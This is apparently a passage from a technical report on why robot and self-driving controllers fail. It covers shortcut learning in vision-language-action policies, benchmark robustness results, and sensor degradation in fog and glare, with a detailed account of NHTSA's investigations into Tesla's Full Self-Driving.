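A controller that receives only the current images has no history from which to recover its past actions, but the images themselves can contain a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three general-purpose robot controllers in a simulator to "put the spoon on the towel." All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Their training data included both tasks, but in separate collections with different surroundings, so the surroundings predicted the task about as well as the instruction did.

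An instruction is often a person's only way of directing such a robot. If the controller ignores it, the robot may carry out a movement it learned in training when people nearby expect a different one.

### How a dataset ties a task to its surroundings

The three controllers had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million robot recordings. Vision-language models often generalise well from fewer images than that, so Xing and colleagues looked for the cause in the structure of the data. They examined 27 of the collection's sub-datasets and found little variety within each. Laboratories usually record a few tasks in a few places, with cameras that rarely move. By the researchers' measure, even DROID, a recent dataset designed to be diverse, was several orders of magnitude less varied than ordinary image datasets. The sub-datasets also hardly overlapped, which the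 researchers call fragmentation. A controller can therefore identify the sub-dataset from the background alone, which narrows down the task.

A controller avoids this if it meets the condition given earlier, P(a | u, v) = P(a | u). For a picking task, u now includes the instruction as well as the object's shape and pose, and v includes the camera's position as well as the background. A controller that meets the condition still has to compensate for the camera's position to find a cup, because where the cup appears in the image depends on both the cup and the camera.

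A shortcut becomes available when u and v are statistically dependent in the training data. Xing and colleagues measure this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the surroundings carry no information about the task and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally weighted sub-datasets that share no tasks and no surroundings, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy, a measure of variety in bits, of u and v within each sub-dataset. If each laboratory records one task from one camera position, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the camera position reveals the task with certainty. If each records four tasks from four positions in every combination, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result falls to one third. Overlap between the sub-datasets lowers the upper limit further, to zero when they share everything. The formula shows how much a network could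 gain from the surroundings, not whether it will use them. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks favour the images because the sub-datasets differ more in appearance than in the wording of their instructions.

Whether a robot learns this shortcut depends on the model as well as the training data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several vision-language-action models on the same two simulated tasks, each recorded from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of episodes. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although it completed only 10% of the swapped tasks. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with another could introduce the shortcut, and neither the replacement's size nor its general benchmark scores predicted whether it would.

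To find out why, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the network's access to one input at a time. In the early layers, the images pushed the internal representation of the action towards the familiar task. Later layers of SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or was in the wrong direction in the models most prone to the shortcut.

### Seven changes to a familiar scene

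LIBERO is a set of simulated table-top tasks on which many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten controllers on the same tasks after changing one aspect of the scene, the robot or the instruction.

| Change | Success of π0 | Success of OpenVLA-OFT | Average fall across ten controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | |
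| External camera's position and field of view | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 points |
| Blur and other image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 points |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 points |
| Background texture | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 points |

Fei and colleagues summarise the results as a fall in performance from 95% to below 30%. That describes the worst cases, such as π0 with a moved camera. OpenVLA-OFT did considerably better with the same change, but every controller lost at least 44 percentage points when the arm started in a different pose. Changes to the layout also revealed a dependence on memorised positions. Adding objects to the table made little difference to five of the controllers, while moving the target object caused a large drop.

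The researchers describe the controllers as largely insensitive to language. A 25-point fall is weak evidence for that claim, but two further tests give stronger support. When the instruction was blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that differ in their target object, and did much worse only on long tasks. The researchers then changed the instruction and the goal to another object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object.

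The benchmark's design explains some of this. If each scene appears with only one task, a controller gains nothing in training by using the instruction. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from a small controller and found that it still completed 97.2% of tasks in LIBERO's Object suite. In the Goal suite, where all the tasks share one scene and only the instruction tells them apart, success fell from 96.8% to 8.8%. This suggests that such models can learn to follow instructions when the scenes in the training data aren't enough to identify the task.

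### Faults in wrist cameras and body readings

Many robot arms carry a second camera on the wrist, which gives a close view of the gripper and the object and makes the controller less dependent on the external camera. In the LIBERO-Plus test with a moved external camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with the wrist camera, while a version without it succeeded 16.8% of the time. But the wrist camera can also slip or come back from a repair in a slightly different position.

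In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a robot's hardware and setup, leaving everything else unchanged. They varied 11 properties at five levels of severity and ran nine controllers through 881,500 episodes. For the eight controllers they tested on every suite, average success fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Twisting the wrist camera by 1 to 15 degrees and sliding it by 2 to 30 millimetres reduced the success of π0.5, the successor to π0, from 96.9% to 67.4% on average. Another controller, NORA, doesn't use the wrist camera, so its success stayed about the same, at 83.8% without the fault and 84.0% with it.

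Average success was also practically unchanged, at 93.1% at the middle level, when Cui and colleagues added random errors to the body readings that tell the controller where the hand is. The software for NORA and a controller called MolmoAct never passes these readings to the network, so the errors could not affect them. In π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, the readings reach the network but have little influence. Even the largest errors, typically 5 centimetres and 8 degrees, changed OpenVLA-OFT's first action by only about 7% of a normal action's size. X-VLA, which outputs absolute hand positions and therefore needs to know where the hand is, had a success rate 20 percentage points lower with the errors.

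A controller can therefore score well when an input is corrupted because it doesn't use that input at all. Errors in the input can't affect it, but it can't fall back on that input when another one fails. Readers of a robustness table need to know which inputs each controller receives.

Cui and colleagues point out that the test also understates the effect of a broken joint sensor. They corrupted only the readings sent to the learned controller, while the low-level controller that moves the arm kept the true values. When they put errors of 2 centimetres into the low-level controller's estimate, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 47%, compared with 96% when only the learned controller's readings were wrong. A real sensor fault would usually affect both controllers, as in the torque rule for walking robots.

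### Accurate on recordings, but unable to act

By contrast, Chen and colleagues' controller, which has about 109 million active parameters, needs its body readings even though a test on recordings suggests otherwise. In their experiment, they removed one input at a time and ran 500 simulated episodes in each of LIBERO's four suites.

| Inputs | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
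| All | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| No instruction | 82.0% | 97.2% | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| No wrist camera | 92.2% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 53.2% |
| No body readings | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

In open-loop evaluation, the controller without body readings was about as accurate as the full one, with hand-position errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large. LIBERO's scenes are so uniform that the images largely reveal where the arm is, at least while it stays on the paths the demonstrations cover. In closed loop, the arm strays from those paths, and the controller mostly failed to grasp anything.

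To check whether these failures came only from unrecoverable situations, Chen and colleagues restarted both controllers from snapshots of the simulated world saved during failed attempts in the Object suite. The full controller completed the task in 94% of trials starting just before the grasp and 92% starting at the grasp, while the one without body readings completed it in 6% of trials from either point. Even from snapshots of the full controller's successful attempts, the version without body readings succeeded only 39% to 50% of the time. The researchers tentatively suggest that direct readings of the arm make it easier to learn a relation between situation and action that still holds when the arm leaves the demonstrated path.

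Some arms may not need body readings. OpenVLA-OFT, a larger model, still scored its normal 97% in the Spatial suite when Cui and colleagues completely corrupted its reported hand position. Chen's controller fell to 33.8% in the same suite without its readings. One test corrupted an input and the other removed it, but both results indicate that a developer has to run a controller in closed loop to find out which inputs it needs.

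### Changing the training data

More data helps if it breaks the link between task and scenery. In an experiment on a real arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two sets of recordings, each pairing one object and its instruction with its own camera position. When they swapped the camera positions, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials and often carried out the wrong instruction. They then added recordings of a third object from both positions. Success on the original two tasks, with the cameras still swapped, rose to 75%, and the robot stopped carrying out the wrong instruction. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera position raised success to 55% without new recordings.

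Adding variety to the training data can strengthen a shortcut if each variation appears with only one task. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of a small model called MiniVLA on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a single task.

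In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) change the data in several ways. They insert plausible distracting objects into the wrist-camera images, away from the path of the grasp, so that the recorded action remains correct. They write more detailed descriptions of the objects and movements. They also add pieces of random motion and failed attempts, each labeled with what the robot did.

They tested the method on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container, using 50 arrangements absent from the training data. π0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 42% of them. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised this to 48%, while the changed data raised it to 84%. The 95% intervals are about ±14 points for the 42% figure and ±10 for the 84% figure, so the improvement is clear even with so few trials.

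Separate trials tested particular shortcuts. When a distracting object was near the wrist camera, the ordinary controller reached for the wrong object 68% of the time and the one trained on changed data 20%. After the gripper had closed on nothing, the ordinary controller still lifted in 82% of trials and the other in 24%. This error is related to copycat behaviour. Increasing the ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised task success from 30% to 48% but reduced the wrong reaches only from 74% to 66%. A developer who tracked only task success would have missed that the shortcut remained nearly intact.

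Training on altered data may protect a robot only against the alterations in that data. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that Fei and colleagues had trained further on the LIBERO-Plus changes. With a repositioned external camera, the extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7%. With a displaced wrist camera, which the extra training did not include, success was 73.0% before and 72.3% after. The extra training also made no real difference when a calibration error slightly rotated the direction of the arm's movements, which leaves the first image unchanged.

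### What removing an input costs

Liu and colleagues tried removing the wrist camera from the real robot, an obvious remedy if an object near the camera distracts the robot.

| Controller | Tasks completed | Reaches for a distracting object | Reaches for the object it is told to take | Lifts after a secure grasp | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 68% | 88% | 94% | 82% |
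| No wrist camera | 26% | 12% | 48% | 90% | 88% |
| Changed training data | 84% | 20% | 90% | 92% | 24% |

Removing the camera made the robot least prone to distraction, but results on everything else were nearly the worst. The robot found the right object only about half the time, and it became slightly more likely to lift an empty gripper because it had lost its closest view of the grasp.

Liu and colleagues also propose a score, GroundFscore, that gives no credit for ignoring an input. R is how much the action changes when an edit to the input shouldn't affect it, and S is the share of the required change that the controller makes when an edit should affect it. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the score is

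2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A controller that ignores an input has R = 0, which is ideal, but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained controllers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for task success. The edits need a known right answer, which the team obtained by recording an expert in both versions of each situation.

### Adjusting the network or its output

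Gerigk and colleagues' method, called task scrubbing, changes the training procedure but keeps all the inputs and the original recordings. During training, a small extra network learns to identify the task from the image features alone, while the image-processing part is adjusted to make it fail. This makes the images an unstable guide to the task, so the instruction is easier to rely on. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features after training, so the method does not delete the information.

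In simulation with swapped viewpoints, task scrubbing raised π0's success from 0% to 48% and eliminated its wrong-task attempts, with almost no loss on familiar combinations. It was less reliable for π0.5. In one of three training runs, the model still followed the shortcut in about 90% of episodes, and average success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. On a real two-armed robot, where the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both predicted the task, one version of SmolVLA went from 0% to 100% success on swapped combinations, though this result comes from one training run and 40 trials. The strength of the scrubbing also needs separate tuning for each model, and the researchers chose it partly by looking at success on swapped combinations, a test that developers can't set up if they don't know which shortcut to expect.

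A displaced wrist camera calls for a different approach, because the controller needs the camera's images but receives them from an unfamiliar angle. *WARP-VLA* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) places an adapter between the image encoder and the rest of the controller. The adapter learns from pairs of simulated images, one from the original camera position and one from a displaced position, to convert the displaced image's features into those of the original. It contains several networks for different displacements and estimates from the image how much weight to give each, so nobody has to measure the new camera position.

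In simulation, moving the camera by 2, 4 and 6 centimetres, with some tilt in half the cases, reduced the success rate of π0.5 from 95.2% to 90.5%, 20.9% and 6.1% respectively. With the adapter, the success rates were 95.5%, 80.5% and 58.8%, which raised the average over the displaced positions from 39.2% to 78.3%. On a real arm with nine 3D-printed camera mounts, the adapter raised the average only from 36.7% to 48.7%, compared with about 80% in the original position. Some improvement is encouraging, since the adapter had seen no real images in training. In one type of failure under large displacements, the robot located the object correctly but then opened the gripper too early.

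Policy contrastive decoding leaves the trained network untouched and changes how the robot chooses among its possible actions. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, run the controller twice, once on the real image o and once on an image ô from which other software has erased the target object. They then choose the action from

π*(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | o) / π(a | ô)]^α

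where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the controller gives a shortcut action a probability of 60% and the right action 40%, and that these become 90% and 10% once the object is gone. With α = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6, so the right action now has a probability of 80%.

When software located the objects automatically, the method raised average success across nine simulated tasks from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for a model called Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. Wu and colleagues report the π0 gain as 8.9%, which is a relative figure; the gain is 5.7 percentage points. On real tasks, they report a relative gain of 108% for π0, so its success rate slightly more than doubled. However, the method lowered Octo's success at closing a drawer from 31% to 21%.

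The formula is also a problem for work near people, because it favours actions that depend on the target object over actions that depend on anything else. Suppose the 60% action in the example is slowing down because a person's hand is close to the object. The formula reduces that action's probability to 20%, so the robot will probably keep reaching. Because these studies mostly measure task success, the change could count as an improvement.

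## Cameras that cannot see and a controller that does not notice

Better training can help a robot that follows the scenery instead of its instruction, because the robot still receives the instruction. But no training will enable a controller to tell an empty road from one where fog completely hides a stopped car. The controller can still slow down or alert a person, but only if something in the system detects that the view is blocked. US regulators are investigating whether that detection works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone.

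### How glare, fog and dust erase an image

Fog droplets deflect part of the light coming from a car ahead and send other light, mostly from the sky, into the camera. The usual model of the result is

brightness in the image = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the object's own brightness, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β is a measure of the fog's density. As d grows, everything fades towards A.

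Suppose β is 0.03 per metre and a dark car differs from the bright background by 200 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Fog reduces the difference to 45 levels at 50 metres, 10 at 100 metres, and about 2 at 150 metres, which is hard to distinguish from the sensor's own noise. Software can increase the contrast, but this also amplifies the noise. Airborne dust has a similar effect but is often patchier, so the view can go from clear to nearly blank within a second or two.

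Glare, by contrast, can saturate a camera's pixels. Each pixel has a maximum reading, and any light above that level gives the same value. If a low sun pushes a whole region of the image to the maximum, a pedestrian there has the same brightness as the sky behind. Light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen also adds a pale haze to the rest of the image. A shorter exposure can recover the bright region but loses detail in the shadows.

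### Why the controller still outputs a path

A policy returns an action for any observation, so Alpamayo-R1 would plan a path even from a completely white image. Networks that classify objects usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so some label always has the highest probability. A high probability shows that the input resembles training examples with that label, but not that the image contains enough information to decide.

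A network that applies what it learned in clear weather to dense fog could underestimate the chance of a car ahead by a factor of about 1,000. Suppose a car is standing 80 metres ahead in 2% of the training images, nearly all of them taken in clear weather. Suppose also that the patch of the image at that distance looks like bare road in only 1 in 1,000 of the images with a car there, but in nearly all of those without one. When the patch looks bare, the chance of a car is then about 0.02 × 0.001 / 0.98, or 1 in 49,000. In dense fog the patch looks the same whether or not a car is there, so the chance stays at 1 in 50.

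Whoever does the braking, the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which an obstacle becomes visible:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With 50 metres of visibility and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a system that starts braking after half a second can safely drive at up to 78 km/h. If the system alerts a person when the obstacle appears, and that person needs two seconds to respond, the limit falls to 55 km/h. Warning the driver about the fog before any obstacle appears avoids most of this reduction.

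### How lidar and radar compare

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar does this with radio waves, and it also uses the change in their frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching. Both emit their own signal, so they work in the dark.

Cameras, lidar and radar perform differently in fog mostly because they use different wavelengths. Fog droplets, typically a few to a few tens of micrometres across, strongly scatter visible light and lidar's near-infrared light, which have wavelengths of around one micrometre. Car radar commonly uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass such small droplets almost undisturbed. Lidar light also has to cross the fog twice. In the fog described above, a pulse reflected from a car 50 metres away returns with 5% of its normal strength, and nearby droplets send back false reflections.

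| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Bright regions lose all detail | Some added noise | Almost no effect |
| Darkness | Depends on headlights and street lights | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Fog or airborne dust | Contrast fades with distance | Shorter range, false reflections | Little effect |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocks part of the view | Blocks part of the view | Can weaken the signal |
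| Traffic lights and signs | Reads them | Detects shapes but not light colours | Cannot read them |

Radar's main weakness is a lack of detail. A beam 2 degrees wide covers 3.5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, about the width of a motorway lane, so an ordinary radar can confuse a stopped car with a sign beside the road or a bridge above it. To avoid braking for every bridge, many driver-assistance systems have given little weight to radar reflections from stationary objects, including stopped cars. Pedestrians also reflect radar waves weakly. Newer high-resolution radars use more antennas to separate objects by height as well as direction.

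### How a fusion network comes to lean on one sensor

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate or action. A fusion network usually has a separate encoder for each sensor, and later layers merge the encoders' outputs. But the controller in a car with both a camera and a radar may still barely use the radar.

Consider a network that estimates how far the car ahead is from the centre of the lane. Suppose that in clear weather the camera's typical error is 0.2 metres and the radar's is 0.6 metres, and that the errors are independent. The best fixed weight for the camera is

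(1/0.2²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.6²) = 0.9

which leaves 0.1 for the radar. If fog then raises the camera's error to 2 metres, the combined estimate has an error of about 1.8 metres, three times that of the radar alone.

Training in clear weather does little to make the network learn more from the radar, because adding radar to the camera lowers the average squared error only from 0.040 to 0.036. A camera encoder that learns quickly can also leave so little error that the radar encoder hardly improves.

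Sensor dropout counters this by blanking out a sensor at random during training. If 60% of the examples contain both sensors and 20% contain each sensor alone, training minimises

0.6 × E(both) + 0.2 × E(camera only) + 0.2 × E(radar only)

where E is the average squared error. Suppose the position of the car ahead varies by about 2 metres in the recordings. Without the camera, a network that hasn't learned to use the radar can only guess, with a squared error of about 4, compared with 0.36 for one that has. After multiplication by 0.2, learning to use the radar now reduces the error by about 0.73, some 180 times as much as before.

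Sensor dropout has limits. A foggy image is harder to recognise as unreliable than a blank one, because it still has normal brightness and a plausible-looking road. Developers therefore also need training examples in which fog or glare spoils the image but the radar reading remains good, so that the network learns to rely more on the radar. Dropout can also make a controller so good at continuing with one sensor that nobody notices the other has failed. A car that has lost its cameras in fog shouldn't keep driving at full speed just because its radar still works.

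### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE24031) in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

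According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage of the investigation, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. As part of that change, it developed a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA does not say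 how many additional crashes there were, and its wording leaves unclear whether FSD also lost or missed a vehicle ahead in all of the original nine.

A controller that loses sight of a vehicle needs a different response from one that never detected it. If the controller detected a car before the glare began, it could keep estimating the car's position for a few seconds from its last known speed. If dust hid the car from the start, the controller has no earlier detection to use, and the safe response is to slow down because of the dust itself.

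The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

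The true number of crashes could be higher. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Of the nine cases, seven came from mandatory crash reports or the media, two from Tesla, and none from owners' complaints. A driver who hits a car in bright sun may not know that the software failed to detect its cameras' poor visibility, which could explain the lack of complaints. The agency requested data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), and on eight in March 2026. How many of these involved poor visibility is not public.

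On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a required step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. The agency now has concerns about both the original and updated versions of Tesla's degradation detection system.

The alleged defect has also become more specific. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, whereas in 2026 it is a failure to detect that the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla could in principle fix that without restoring radar, for example with a system that recognises fog early, slows down and hands control to the driver in time.

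### "Radar Saves Us"

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) excludes conditions that a car can clear for itself, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights. For the remaining conditions, the agency asks which ones the system can't recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others, and how much time passes between recognition, alert and disengagement. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

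The agency asks about Tesla's "vision failsafe", the software that assesses the cameras' view. It wants to know how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the threshold for a warning, and how often the software gave false alarms or missed a real problem. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, the alert annoys drivers less, but they are more likely to miss it if they aren't looking at the screen.

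The request that attracted the most attention is for emails, meeting notes, tests and supporting data related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had handed over during the preliminary stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. The title alone can't support that conclusion because, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out, it could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario.

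Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. As of December 5, 2026, no response from Tesla was public, and the agency had announced neither a recall nor the end of its investigation. Tesla may well have answered privately. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the company's marked answers secret permanently because disclosure would help competitors, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version.

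### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended removing radar by arguing that a second sensor can add more error than information. In a post reprinted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio.

The argument has some merit. Suppose that in clear weather the cameras miss 1 in 1,000 stopped cars and mistake 1 in 10,000 bridges for an obstacle, while an ordinary radar misses 1 in 10 stopped cars and mistakes 1 in 100 bridges for an obstacle. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, and their errors are independent, it misses only 1 stopped car in 10,000. But it also brakes for about 1 bridge in 100, a hundred times as often as with cameras alone. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it almost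 never brakes for a bridge, but it misses about 1 stopped car in 10.

Braking on either signal helps more in fog. If the cameras then miss half of the stopped cars and the radar still misses 1 in 10, this rule reduces the misses from 1 in 2 with cameras alone to 1 in 20. Any fixed rule will therefore perform worse than it could in either clear weather or fog. A good fusion system would rely more on radar as the cameras' view gets worse, which again requires it to detect the change.

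Musk conceded part of this in messages that Electrek published, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but maintained that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says high-resolution radars are now widely available. If so, the objection to ordinary radar does not settle which sensors Tesla should fit today. Competitors and many experts have warned that cameras alone may not be reliable enough in poor visibility, according to The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026).

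Musk also argues that cameras and a neural network should be able to drive because people drive with their eyes. This is a reasonable argument that cameras can suffice in ordinary conditions, but it is weaker for fog, where human eyes fail too and a careful driver slows down.

In April 2025 Tesla told investors that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Cameras normally compress the sensor's readings into an image suited to human eyes, discarding some differences between very bright tones. A network that receives the less processed readings could use those differences to find a pedestrian against a bright sky. This would not help where the sensor has reached its maximum reading, and it would do much less in fog, where the light from a hidden car never reaches the lens. The agency has asked Tesla for its tests, a list of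 the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

Tesla's manuals make the driver responsible. They require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, as Topka (2025), the director of the agency's defects office, noted in an email to the company. An attentive driver would notice fog without an alert, but can't tell by looking through the windscreen how much the cameras have lost. A sun visor shields the driver's eyes but not the cameras, and smooth driving gives the impression that the car is handling the conditions.

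According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency has asked Tesla to account for 15 public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". If drivers believed such statements, their attention was a weaker safeguard than the manuals suggest.

### Braking when nothing is there

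A controller can also brake when nothing is in the way. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating "phantom braking" in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, which slowed abruptly on clear roads with FSD, Autopilot or adaptive cruise control engaged. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many described sunny weather with shadows on the road, and most overrode the braking with the accelerator.

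NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the case on June 29, 2026, without requiring any action from Tesla. After removing duplicates, the agency had counted about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 vehicles and had identified no collisions. Following distance helps explain why. When a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, a vehicle behind it that keeps its speed gets about 7 metres closer. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of more than 60 metres. A driver half a second behind has only about 16 metres, and the gap keeps shrinking until that driver brakes.

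Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, but the closure is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

Complaints of unneeded braking began to rise in November 2021, a few months after Tesla removed radar, and NHTSA found that some of Tesla's own data aligned with the switch to cameras alone. These records complicate Musk's argument about radar, because if radar had been the main source of false alarms, removing it should have made such braking rarer. The evidence about radar is weak, however, because the new vision software was immature and complaints also rose with publicity about a recall and the investigation itself. The later decline shows that Tesla could greatly reduce the complaints without bringing radar back.

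A developer can reduce false braking by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes. In fog, however, even a real obstacle gives only weak evidence, so the same change can make the car miss more obstacles. In its low-visibility investigation, the agency has asked Tesla for details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. Tesla's answer could show whether reducing false braking made its cars miss more obstacles, but there is no public evidence that it did.

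### What nine crashes can establish

If the agency's account is correct, FSD has repeatedly continued into glare, fog or dust without warning the driver in time. Nine crashes are enough to show that this kind of failure occurs, and it can matter for safety even if it is rare. Recordings from the cars can show what the cameras captured, what the software detected and when the alert came.

The nine cases can't show how often this failure happens. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026 alone, in all kinds of weather, so the nine are a small and specially selected group. Even if nine were a complete count, the 95% interval from chance alone would be about 4 to 17. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven in similar conditions. The agency has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model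 but not by visibility, so its figures may still not be enough to calculate a rate for fog or glare.

The cases also don't show that radar would have prevented the crashes. An ordinary radar might have detected a moving vehicle ahead through dust but missed the pedestrian or filtered out a stopped car. The controller might also have learned to give the radar almost no weight. Human drivers crash in fog and glare too, so a comparison with them needs the same roads and conditions.

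A fair test would compare two versions of the same car in the same fog, dust and low sun. One version would have a modern high-resolution radar and a network trained to use it, and the other would have cameras alone. The test would measure how often each version missed obstacles or braked unnecessarily, and how many seconds of warning it gave the driver.

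## Objects and hazards that are detected but misinterpreted

In Tesla's low-visibility crashes, the cameras captured too little of the road. A car can also detect a hazard in time, with every sensor working, and still drive into it. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it killed her. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco registered a collision with a person and then drove on with her underneath. In 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected floodwater and kept going.

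Cars like these combine trained networks with hand-written rules. The published records for Uber and Cruise are detailed enough to separate the wrong estimate from the rule that turned it into dangerous motion, but those for Waymo are not.

### From detection to planning

Modular driving software typically interprets a scene in steps. Detection finds that something occupies a region of space. Classification labels it, for example as a pedestrian or vehicle. Tracking links detections of the same object over time. Prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions.

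In the simplest version, tracking and prediction work like this:

velocity = (position now − earlier position) / time between them

predicted position = position now + velocity × time ahead

Suppose a person is 5 metres to the left of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, while the car is 70 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The car will arrive in 3.5 seconds, by which time the person will have walked 4.9 metres. A planner that receives this prediction brakes. But if the software has lost the person's earlier position, it can't calculate a velocity and has to assume one. If it assumes zero, it predicts that the person will stay 5 metres clear of the path, and the car keeps its speed. The sensors measured the person's position correctly in both cases.

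The planner usually works from a list of objects and predicted paths rather than from the sensor readings, so errors in the list carry over into its plan. A wrong label can lead to a wrong predicted path, since prediction often depends on the label. For example, the software may expect a bicycle to follow the lane and a pedestrian to cross it. Engineers can reduce the harm by giving the planner several possible paths with their probabilities, so that the car slows down even for a 10% chance that someone will cross. An end-to-end model may have no list of objects, but it can misinterpret a scene in the same way.

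### Uber in Tempe, 2018

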